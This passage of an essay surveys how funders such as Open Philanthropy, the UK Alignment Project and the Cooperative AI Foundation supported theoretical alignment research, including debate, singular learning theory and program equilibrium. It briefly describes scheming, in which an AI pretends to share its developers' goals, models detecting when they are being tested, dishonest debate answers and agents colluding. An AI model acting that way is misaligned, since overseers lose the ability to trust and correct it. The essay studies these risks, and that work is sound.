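The learner switches from A to B at about 49,000 examples. If A is a crude rule like "say whatever gets a good rating" and B is what the developers wanted, the learner will settle on A until it has seen enough data. Alignment researchers are interested because someone who could measure both coefficients might work out how much data would change the result.

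For a trained network, researchers use a local version of the coefficient. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it in 2023. They make many small random changes to the network's parameters while pulling them back towards the trained values $w^*$ and towards low loss, and then measure how much worse the network performs on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(E[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

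With a million examples, an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. Lau and colleagues found the method accurate on simplified networks whose true coefficients mathematicians had already worked out, including some with 100 million parameters.

That shows the measurement works, but not that the coefficient predicts anything about ordinary training. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability from A to B however far apart they are, but gradient descent moves a single network in small steps, so it may get stuck at A or never come near either region. The formula is also about the number of examples, whereas developers care about what happens during training, when the amount of data may not change.

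Zhongtian Chen and colleagues examined this gap in 2023 with a tiny network that must represent several features in two dimensions. They calculated which arrangements of the features a Bayesian learner would move between as the amount of data grew. When they trained the network with gradient descent, it moved among the same arrangements, generally from simple ones with high loss to complex ones with low loss. This is encouraging, but the network was small enough that they could work out the arrangements by hand.

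In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient while training a language model with about three million parameters. The estimate rose in stages, with flat stretches between them. These stages roughly matched what the model was learning, first common word pairs, then longer phrases, then how to copy patterns from earlier in the text. In 2025 researchers at Timaeus, an organization built around the theory, reported that the coefficient tracks how much the much larger Pythia language models can be compressed before their performance drops.

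In January 2026 George Wang and Daniel Murfet moved from measuring networks to influencing what they learn. They trained networks to check whether brackets match, using a task in which more than one algorithm gets every training example right. By using the learning coefficient to choose the training data, they could affect which algorithm the network learned. This is a small version of what alignment researchers would want to do with good and bad goals, though nobody has yet done it with the goals of a large model.

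In 2023 Joar Skalse, another alignment researcher, made the most important objection, which is that the theory explains why a Bayesian learner prefers simple regions but not why the functions in those regions should work well on new data. That depends on how well the network's measure of simplicity suits the real world. The objection still looks right, and Open Philanthropy asked for much the same explanation when it wrote in its guide that theories of generalization should explain what makes real-world data so learnable.

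Singular learning theory should nevertheless pass the real-world validity test. It starts from an unrealistic learner, but researchers have checked its claims on real networks and already run their tools on language models. Open Philanthropy's example projects also included studying the theory's main weakness, the gap between its idealized limits and actual deep learning, so applicants could qualify by proposing to work on that.

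A proposal based on the same theory would have been harder to justify in 2021. Watanabe's main results were already more than a decade old, but nobody had a practical way to measure the local coefficient of a large network. A proposal to develop one might have fitted under interpretability, though a reviewer would have had little evidence that it would be useful.

### Low-probability estimation

Open Philanthropy was more interested in a newer problem, which Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set out in 2024 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded. The problem is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a certain kind of output, given an exact description of how its inputs are generated, when the probability is too small to measure by random testing.

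A model that does something terrible on one prompt in a million has about a 94% chance of passing a test of 65,536 random prompts. If people then send it a billion similar prompts a day, it will do the terrible thing about 1,000 times a day. Real prompts may also differ from the test prompts in a way that makes the behaviour more common.

As a harmless substitute, Wu and Hilton studied how often small language models with one, two or four layers pick a particular unlikely next token (a word or piece of a word). For each of eight kinds of input, they ran the models about 4.3 billion times to measure the true frequencies. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. The measured frequencies are rough at the bottom of this range, because a one-in-a-billion token would turn up only about four times in 4.3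 billion runs.

One family of methods, called importance sampling, makes the rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate. Suppose a prompt has three words, each drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones, and the model misbehaves only if every word is the trigger for its position. The true probability is one in a billion. A researcher who has found the triggers can draw the trigger half the time at each position, so that the model misbehaves on one prompt in eight. The prompt with all three triggers is $500^3$, or 125 million, times less likely under the original distribution, so the researcher divides one in eight by 125 million and gets one in a billion again.

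The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't involve searching for a bad prompt. The simplest version runs the model on ordinary prompts and records how far the target token's score falls below the highest-scoring token's. It then fits a bell curve to these shortfalls and calculates the chance of a shortfall below zero. If the average shortfall is five standard deviations, the estimate is about one in 3.5 million.

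A more elaborate version splits the model's internal state on each prompt into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. It can then combine the first part from one prompt with the second part from another, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It counts how many of these would produce the target token.

Both families beat plain random sampling, and importance sampling beat activation extrapolation. Yet Open Philanthropy was more excited about improving activation extrapolation, because it might still work when the conditions for misbehaviour are too rare or complicated for a search to find. For example, a model might misbehave only when a prompt contains the solution to a code that nobody can break. This seems a reasonable bet, but the reason for it is theoretical. Open Philanthropy evidently still used theory to decide which experiments were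 important, even though it asked for experiments.

ARC has since made its aim more general. In late 2025 it reported that it was concentrating on predicting a network's average output from the network's parameters, more accurately than random sampling could with the same amount of computing. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge to researchers who want to explain networks completely. ARC still could not fully explain some of these networks, which are far smaller than deployed language models with many billions of parameters.

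Low-probability estimation did well because the researchers stated the problem in terms of a trained model, and because anyone can check a new method on cases where brute force gives the answer. It would have done badly if reviewers had judged only how close the methods were to practical use. A theorist can provide this kind of problem statement and test without having a finished application.

### An embedded-agency proposal under the same criteria

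Open Philanthropy's 2021 call was titled as a request for alignment projects "that work with deep learning systems", which excluded work on the five-and-ten problem. In 2025, an applicant could have applied to work on that problem under three of the call's research areas.

Under inductive biases, the proposal would fail on real-world validity, because it makes no claim about trained networks that anyone could check.

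The area for new agendas wouldn't suit such a proposal much better. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to explain how success would help against threats such as scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Demski and Garrabrant didn't expect the problem they described to cause a disaster, so an honest applicant probably couldn't meet this requirement, though a dishonest one could make up a threat. The need for some real-world feedback would also be hard to meet.

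In the remaining area, the nature of agency, an experienced researcher could meet the written criteria without an experiment. The applicant would still have to argue that the insights might transfer to language models, but could do so plausibly. Developers now test a model many times before they release it, so how it usually behaves matters more than any single action, as was true of the would-be security guard in the survey's example. That wouldn't make a solution to the five-and-ten problem useful for training, but the argument might be enough for a call that requires only plausibility.

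The proposal would therefore most likely be rejected at the high bar, where reviewers who doubted their own expertise would have to decide whether it was exceptional. It might not even be submitted, because Open Philanthropy encouraged anyone with a choice of topics to pick a different one. An outsider couldn't tell whether a proposal was rejected because it was weak or because the reviewers couldn't judge it.

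A proposal on subsystem alignment would have a much better chance. Open Philanthropy wanted theories of how likely scheming is to arise during training, which is close to the survey's question. The applicant would have to ask that question about gradient descent and propose a test on a toy model. This would change the research substantially, but it would still address the original question.

### The theory grants that followed

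Open Philanthropy funded theory around the time of the 2025 call, though the public records don't always connect a grant to the call. Good Ventures is the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, and its *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totalling \$1,557,000 for Timaeus's work on singular learning theory. The award date is January 2025, before the call opened, so singular learning theory already had support when Open Philanthropy listed it as an example.

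Good Ventures also lists \$1,650,000 over three years for the University of Texas at Austin, where Scott Aaronson leads research on AI safety and computational complexity, the theory of how much computing a problem needs. OptimAI Lab (2025) announced two years of funding that May for theory and algorithms to make language models forget information. This grant fits the call more closely, because robust unlearning was one of the 21 areas.

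Theorists also received money through a separate budget for building up the field. Good Ventures lists a grant of \$326,630 from this budget for ILIAD Odyssey, a 2025 conference on theoretical alignment research. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists another \$1,686,290 for academics to study parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. These grants paid for people to meet and learn, so an agent foundations researcher could benefit from them without meeting the criteria for a technical project.

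The grants above are small compared with the technical safety team's total spending, but they are an incomplete sample. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the team gave \$40 million in 2024 and would give over \$140 million in 2025. In the comments on Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), a colleague credited him with funding dozens of projects in theory and interpretability, and thought that without him these grants would have been fewer and less impactful.

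Mendel had worked mostly on mathematical theory before he became a grantmaker, and he was one of Chen's co-authors on the 2023 test of singular learning theory. His background suggests that theory was held back partly by a shortage of people who could judge it. The team had only three grant investigators at the time, and Mendel wrote that when it neglected a topic, this was often because nobody had time to think about it or could tell good proposals from bad. His background also helps explain why singular learning theory did well while research on agency faced a warning. Familiarity may have helped the reviewers see real merit, but it also favored theories that somebody on the staff already understood.

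A grantmaker who understands a subject can also change what people apply for. Jason Gross, who works on formal proofs about software and neural networks, once asked Mendel for \$10,000 to run an experiment. After several conversations, he and Rajashree Agrawal received \$1 million to start something more ambitious, and they later founded a company that verifies software. Applicants in an area that no grantmaker knows well are unlikely to get this kind of help, even if the first 300 words of their application are good.

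After three calls with the team, one critic thought that it could fund work on what the critic considered the hard parts of alignment, but that most of its grantmakers didn't understand those parts well enough. The critic suggested letting experienced researchers give out some of the money. That would bring in the missing expertise, but a small field would again be judging its own work.

Theorists could also apply elsewhere. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a list of projects funded by the British government research agency ARIA, includes Murfet's work on singular learning theory. It also includes the agent foundations group Dovetail and Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents, both close to the area that Open Philanthropy discouraged.

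## The UK Alignment Project

ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, a larger British fund that asked theorists directly for proposals. AISI opened it in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and offered most projects between £50,000 and £1 million. The fund was large for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had funded about \$12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. That figure covers a narrower category than the \$40 million Mendel reported for his whole team.

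UK AISI wrote the research agenda as a set of questions for each discipline, so that a mathematician or an economist could go straight to the familiar part. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* orders the disciplines roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. In its announcement on the forum LessWrong, The Alignment Project said it had deliberately chosen areas that AI safety researchers underrate. Two of the advisers UK AISI lists, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the fund for seeking provable guarantees. When applicants asked whether the fund preferred theoretical or empirical studies, UK AISI answered in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference.

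### What applicants had to show

An application had to pass all five of the criteria in UK AISI's *How to apply*:

- *Relevance*: it addresses the fund's objectives and defines its problem well.
- *Feasibility*: it has clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and a realistic budget and timetable.
- *Innovation*: it goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
- *Actionability*: it will produce tangible outputs, and the applicant can explain how they will have an effect.
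- *Capacity*: the team has the skills and resources to deliver.

To meet the relevance criterion, a project had to help prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions or help design systems that don't attempt them. The criterion didn't mention deep learning, and fitting one of the listed research areas was preferred but not required. A proposal from an economist with a theorem about any AI system that has the wrong incentives could therefore pass, though Open Philanthropy's 2021 call would have excluded it.

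Most of the pressure to connect with real systems came from the actionability criterion. Applicants had to consider what industry or regulators need and say how their findings would reach the people who could use them. *How to apply* asks for outputs that can contribute to applications, policy or the development of safe AI. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks only for tangible outputs in line with the research priorities, which is easier for a theorist to satisfy. A proof that answers one of the agenda's open questions would clearly count, and UK AISI accepted research papers as deliverables.

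Applicants proposing deconfusion research would probably have found it harder to show feasibility than relevance, since they can't list the expected outcomes. AISI also paid its grants monthly in arrears, subject to milestone reports, and expected a typical project to last a year.

Because a proposal must pass all five criteria, small disadvantages compound. If an applied proposal has an independent 80% chance of passing each criterion, it has a 33% chance of passing them all. If a theoretical proposal has the same chance on three criteria but 60% on feasibility and actionability, its overall chance is 18%. Under a scoring system, an outstanding idea could have made up for a vague plan.

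Reviewers may have been more flexible than this rule suggests. UK AISI also told applicants that it would judge their first submissions "holistically", and that those most likely to succeed would clearly show relevance, feasibility and practical impact. The emphasis on practical impact probably discouraged applicants with foundational questions.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those.

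At the first stage, applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem, why it mattered, how they would solve it and what was new. They had another 500 for deliverables and a timetable, and 200 for the budget. AISI's research sponsors, the experts who would later help the shortlisted applicants, judged these forms against the five criteria. AISI's timetable, published before it could know how many people would apply, allowed a week for this. Eight hundred full-length forms would come to nearly a million words.

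Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks to improve the proposal's theory of change, plan and budget. A separate panel judged the revised proposals. AISI kept sponsors off this panel to avoid "advocacy bias". Individual funders could also apply their own criteria.

Dewey's 100 hours with MIRI's agenda showed that this kind of help addresses a real difficulty. A mathematician who is new to the subject may have a useful theorem but not know how it could affect a trained system, and a sponsor can supply the missing steps. But only the 101 shortlisted people got this help. The other 700 or so had to make the case alone in part of a 500-word statement, and AISI gave them no individual feedback.

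Suppose 40 theoretical and 40 applied proposals would prove useful. The first stage passes 20 of the theoretical ones and 32 of the applied ones, because reviewers find the relevance of theory harder to see. Without the sponsors' help, the panel would fund half of the remaining theoretical proposals and three-quarters of the applied ones, or 10 and 24. If that help raises the rate for theory to three-quarters, the totals are 15 and 24. The second stage then funds both kinds at the same rate, but a useful applied proposal is still 60% more likely to be funded than a useful theoretical one. AISI could measure the first stage's actual effect by offering the same help to a random sample of the applicants it rejected and sending their proposals to the panel.

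The bias against theory may well have been smaller here than at other funders, since several people at AISI were theorists themselves. But the requirement risked favoring theory that was already on the agenda, because applicants working on it had a much easier time writing the 500 words. In its LessWrong announcement, The Alignment Project acknowledged that some parts of the agenda were more detailed because its own teams or their collaborators had worked on them, and that many of the alignment questions were about a method called debate.

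It also matters how well anyone can judge a safety proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on 92 pairs of proposals that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do as well about 4% of the time, and this was the best of several models, so it may have had little ability. A fund with 800 applications can't yet leave the first stage of assessing them to a model.

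People matched the experts 77% of the time, which is much better than guessing. If three reviewers at that level made independent mistakes, their majority vote would match the experts 87% of the time, but real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. The study measured agreement with experts, not whether the research turned out to be useful. If experts generally undervalue idealized work, a reviewer who shares that prejudice will score well.

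### Which theory got through

The awards funded a good deal of theoretical work. The table combines projects from AISI's announcement with those in Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

| Researchers | Subject |
|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget |
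| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | The design of interactions between people and AI systems that may be misaligned |
| Zhijing Jin | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents |
| Ben Van Roy | A general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system |
| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | What data agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences |
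| Linglong Kong | Whether developers can rely on corrective training after a model's release |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | A training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution |
| Yonatan Kahn | Simulated particle-physics data for testing theories of learning |
| Bei Jiang | Statistics for estimating very rare failures of language models |

None of these projects is agent foundations work in MIRI's sense, since none aims to develop a theory of ideal reasoning or of embedded agents. Nine awards are too few to show that no such project won funding. Van Roy's project comes closest, addressing much the same question as the subsystem alignment section of *Embedded Agency* but applying it to training.

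Two other projects address problems that theorists had already encountered. Kahn will generate data from simulated physics, so that researchers know the underlying quantities and can check whether a network has learned them. This is close to the simulated-world experiment that Wentworth planned in 2021. Silverstein and Ganguli are approaching the gap between singular learning theory's ideal learner and ordinary training from the training side. If a practical training method followed a known distribution, theorists could predict more about where it will end up. The project will test this at a meaningful scale and examine whether it helps steer training towards aligned solutions.

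The fund also supported engineering and experiments. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes ongoing research into whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

### OpenAI's reason for contributing

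By the time AISI announced the awards, new backers had raised the total to £27 million. About a fifth came from OpenAI, which gave \$7.5 million in February 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that some alignment funding should go to work that would still be useful if today's "dominant methods" don't scale as well as the company expects. In that case, OpenAI thought, a strong field doing foundational and conceptual work outside the big laboratories would be especially important.

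Open Philanthropy had reasoned almost the opposite way in 2021, when it limited its call for proposals to deep learning because it expected the danger to come from there. Both positions can be sensible. OpenAI already spends heavily on aligning its own models, so a little more money for the same research would add less than money for research with different assumptions.

The phrase "dominant methods" could refer to deep learning or to current ways of aligning it. As of late 2026, there is little sign that deep learning is reaching its limits. It seems more likely that current alignment methods won't keep up with AI progress, because models' reasoning has become much harder to monitor. Most of the nine theory projects could help with that problem. If developers built advanced AI in an entirely different way, the work on incentives and game theory would probably still apply, but a better method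 for training neural networks would not.

OpenAI didn't ask for any influence over the selection, so its money paid for more of the proposals that did well on AISI's five criteria, whether or not they matched OpenAI's reason for giving.

### Prover-estimator debate

Debate is a way to train AI systems on work that people can't fully check. Two systems argue about an answer, and a person judges only the small point where the argument ends. For example, one system might write a large software change while the other looks for faults in it. If they end up disagreeing about which version of a library the company uses, the judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

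The method has a known weakness, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two different 300-digit primes. She divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. But to find out which one he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If Bob has to pick one claim to challenge, he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose. (Here the judge could run the same quick test, but many hard questions have no such short cut.)

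Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob a different job:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states a probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says that Bob's probability is too high, or that it is too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach something a person can judge.

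Bob can now say that each of the 1,000 ranges has a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor, which is right on average, so he no longer has to find the false claim. As a simplification, suppose that when Alice calls a probability too low, she gains 1 minus that probability if the claim is true and loses the probability itself if the claim is false. She would gain 0.001 on each of the 999 true claims and lose 0.999 on the false one. If she doesn't know where the divisor is, her expected gain is zero.

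If Alice does know, Bob needs to know too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. They construct this Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. This gives them *soundness*, meaning that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable effort. They also prove *completeness*, meaning that an honest prover can win against any estimator if she can break the question into claims she can solve and her argument is stable.

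An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its separate claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Alice's argument is unstable even when her number is prime. If the probability that each range contains no divisor falls from 100% to 99.9%, it could be certain that one of the ranges contains a divisor, which would overturn the conclusion. An argument that needs only seven of its ten claims to be true is more stable. If the probability of each claim falls from 100% to 95%, the chance that four or more are false is at most 12.5%, however the claims depend on one another.

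An honest prover who has only unstable arguments will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and it is safer to reject both. Soundness doesn't depend on stability. They add that people should be suspicious anyway of an argument that needs many fuzzy judgements to be exactly right. That seems true of legal or medical advice, but it is less convincing for mathematics, where a valid proof can have 1,000 steps and need every one of them. Once the theorem exists, a funder could reasonably ask for a study of how often useful arguments are stable, using arguments collected from current models.

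The guarantee applies to an equilibrium, where neither player can do much better by changing strategy. In this version, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response. During training, though, Alice and Bob are networks that gradient descent adjusts a little at a time, and they may never reach the equilibrium. For example, the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random a third of the time, but two players who always switch to whatever beats the other's last move will keep cycling through the moves. In a debate, Bob might stop improving before he could estimate probabilities well. The judge would then reward Alice for some false answers. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover a Bob who estimates probabilities so poorly.

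UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, one part of the fund's agenda, treats this as an open problem. It asks whether theorists can detect that training has got stuck, and whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training reaches an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. It also asks about the errors that remain after successful training, because these guarantees cover all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction were one in 10,000, a system that answered a million questions a day could still give 100 dishonest answers daily, and in some settings one would be enough to cause a disaster.

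So far, experimenters have mostly used the general idea of debate rather than this result. The language-model experiments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite showed some improvement in judges' accuracy on standard datasets, but they were done in 2023 and 2024, before the new protocol. In 2026 a team at Arcadia Alignment began experiments intended to connect debate theory to practical alignment tasks, with Jacob Pfau, formerly of AISI's alignment team, as one of its mentors.

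### Kosoy's agents and real hardware

In its agenda, AISI also made a request of researchers working on the theory of ideal agents, using Vanessa Kosoy's work as its example. In the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy treats an agent as a learner in an unknown environment and tries to prove limits on its *regret*, the reward it loses by not knowing from the start how the environment works.

Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 40%. A learner that tries each machine 50 times will win about ten fewer times than if it had played the better one all 100 times. If it then always plays the better machine, it loses nothing more, so over 10,000 plays its regret (the shortfall from always playing the better machine) averages only about 0.001 wins per play. Kosoy wants guarantees like this for agents in far more complicated environments.

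A learner needs a set of environments that it considers possible. A Solomonoff inductor considers every computable environment, so nobody can run it. UK AISI wanted guarantees for agents that can run on "frontier-scale hardware", meaning the largest computers now in use for AI, so that alignment proofs would apply to real systems. It proposed looking for a more limited language for describing environments, while still favoring simple descriptions, and named two of Kosoy's ideas as candidates. Planning in this language and calculating the agent's expected regret should each take time at most polynomial in the length of the description.

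For descriptions of 100 bits, checking every possibility would take about $10^{30}$ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. At the same speed, a method that takes $n^3$ steps for $n$ bits would need a million steps, or a thousandth of a second. Requiring the number of steps to grow no faster than a fixed power of $n$ rules out methods as slow as checking every possibility. It doesn't guarantee that a method is practical, since $n^{10}$ would be $10^{20}$ steps, or about 3,000 years.

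This seems like a good way to ask a theorist to show relevance. The theorist can keep the same subject and methods, but has to remove one specific idealization and meet a goal that another mathematician can check by reading the proof. Success would show that guarantees of this type don't require a computer that couldn't exist. The theory still wouldn't apply to language models, which don't plan by consulting an explicit list of possible environments, but someone could then work on the next gap.

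Another question in the same agenda is about agents that run code or call other models while they think. AISI wants a way for such an agent to learn how its internal computing channel works, with a proven limit on its mistakes. An agent that has to reason about computations inside itself would fit the subject of *Embedded Agency*, but AISI justifies the question by noting that leading AI systems already do this. The fund therefore invited some agent foundations work, at least from people who recognized their subject under the heading of learning theory.

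### What AI-produced proofs change

Proving theorems became much easier in 2026, because AI systems can now find difficult proofs and write them in a form that a computer can check step by step.

Lowering the cost of working out proofs can justify funding theories that are less likely to be relevant to real systems. Suppose a theory would be worth £5 million if it applied to real systems, and has a 5% chance of doing so. Its expected value is £250,000, so a funder should turn it down if a team needs £300,000 to work out the proofs, but pay for it if the team needs only £30,000.

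The saving applies to only part of the work, however. An earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one claim is, given others). Three of its authors corrected this by using each claim's own probability. A computer could have checked the proof, but not whether either definition describes the arguments people find convincing. The five-and-ten problem is an even clearer case, since nobody has yet said exactly what a solution would have to do. Deconfusion consists largely of this kind of work, and the TASTE results give little reason to think that models can choose the right questions by themselves.

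When proofs are easier to produce, reviewers also have more theorems to read. A funder therefore has more reason to ask why the applicant picked that question, even though an irrelevant proof wastes less money.

Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit, argues that theory will become more valuable as AI systems do more of the research. Its founders expect to have far more automated projects than anyone can assess, and think theory can help pick out the promising ones. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". This is plausible if the proof's assumptions hold in trained systems, but if they don't, the proof could misdirect many automated experiments.

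### After the first round

When AISI announced the 60 awards, it planned to open another round in summer 2026. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

Several of the people behind the fund had also left AISI. In June, Geoffrey Irving, who had been AISI's chief scientist and co-wrote the paper on prover-estimator debate, founded Resolution with other members of AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus. A month later, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed \$160 million to Resolution. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the commitment the organization's biggest technical safety grant so far.

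Coefficient Giving, which had hesitated over \$1.5 million a year for MIRI in 2016, was now making its largest technical grant to Resolution, a group that argues for theory. But Resolution's theorists work on debate and on the training of neural networks, so the grant doesn't show that Coefficient Giving has changed its mind about idealized agents. The money also goes to a single organization, whereas anyone with an eligible host could apply to the Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, \$108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to give a small part of the guaranteed money to alignment researchers elsewhere.

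## The Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences calls of 2026

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems, issued a call with Schmidt Sciences (the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt), Google DeepMind, ARIA and Google.org. The UK Alignment Project had invited game theorists to apply if they could explain how their findings would have an effect, but this call rules out most classical game theory. Its relevance requirement is stricter than Open Philanthropy's or AISI's. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call allowed experiments on small neural networks, whereas this one requires applicants to engage with frontier models acting as agents in realistic conditions.

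### What the joint call asked for

AI agents increasingly deal with agents that someone else has deployed. For example, a shopping agent might negotiate with a seller's agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that making each model safe separately isn't enough, because interacting agents can collude, come into conflict or destabilize one another.

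The funders offered up to \$10 million in total, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Projects could last one or two years and receive up to \$300,000 in the lower tier or up to \$1 million in the upper tier. Reviewers were to weigh each project's fit with the research agenda, rigour, potential impact, feasibility, team and budget. They were also to consider whether companies were likely to solve the problem anyway. Each funder could add conditions. Theoretical projects could meet the impact criterion, because materially advancing scientific understanding of the subject was enough.

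The strict part is a list of exclusions, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*. Two of them matter most to theorists:

- *Toy systems*: proposals that don't engage with frontier-model agents under realistic deployment conditions. This covers repeated games and simple auctions, unless the applicant has a "concrete and credible methodology" for extending the results to populations of agents that use natural language and tools and have persistent memory.
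- *Non-technical work*: purely conceptual, philosophical or policy work without technical elements or a plausible path to real-world implementation.

A theorem has technical elements, so it would probably survive the second exclusion, but a theorem about a simple game would fail the first.

The funders give little explanation for this. Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, credits stylised games with important progress but says they "face important limitations", which it doesn't list. It also says a shortage of realistic, reproducible test environments is holding up experiments.

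Tewolde, one of the Foundation's PhD fellows, gives a better reason in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. It describes an experiment called CoopEval, which compares four ways to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. They can play repeatedly, see each other's reputations, let a mediator choose for them, or sign contracts that transfer payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues proved that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms can sustain that outcome in equilibrium. They then had six language models play with each mechanism and scored the results from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (the cooperative outcome).

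| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, two versions | 0.23 and 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

The theorem gives the same guarantee for each mechanism, so it can't explain why contracts did so much better than reputation. Tewolde warns that other implementations could change the ranking, but someone designing a marketplace for AI agents would still learn little from the theorem alone. CoopEval also uses stylised games, so it too would have needed a plan for richer environments to avoid the exclusion.

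### Program equilibrium as a test case

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use the traditional payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, they get 3 | You get 0, they get 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, they get 0 | You get 1, they get 1 |

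Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more. Two selfish players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

Suppose each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other's code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium in 2004 as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the simplest cooperative example CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, so selfish players can cooperate even in a single game.

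CliqueBot is fragile, because adding a harmless comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. Barasz and colleagues study a sturdier program, FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, and both cooperating and both defecting look consistent. Löb's theorem, which made the agent in the five-and-ten problem take the \$5, settles the matter in favour of cooperation:

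1. Let $C$ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If $C$ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so $C$ is true.
3. The proof system can follow this reasoning about FairBot's code, so it proves "if $C$ is provable, then $C$ is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it also proves $C$.
5. Each FairBot finds that proof, and both cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, if its proof system proves only true statements. It also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages. The proof above ignores limits on computing power, but a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a large enough length also cooperates with itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this limited version into a form that a computer can check.

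The toy-systems exclusion would clearly rule out a proposal to prove more theorems of this kind. It would also have ruled out Tennenholtz's paper, which introduced the concept of program equilibrium. Yet the funders wanted to use that concept. The joint call's agenda cites the paper and suggests that an agent could make a credible promise by delegating to a sub-agent whose code others can check.

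### What a credible extension would contain

An applicant would first have to decide what the agents can read. Nobody can prove much about a language model's behaviour from its billions of parameters. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) instead used strategies written in plain language. One player either splits a sum equally or keeps it all, and a language model makes that choice by reading both players' strategies and applying the deciding player's. Of nine strategies, the most successful shared with exactly those players who would share with it, and the least successful always kept everything. Glass also describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, in which the top three ignored the code and played at random.

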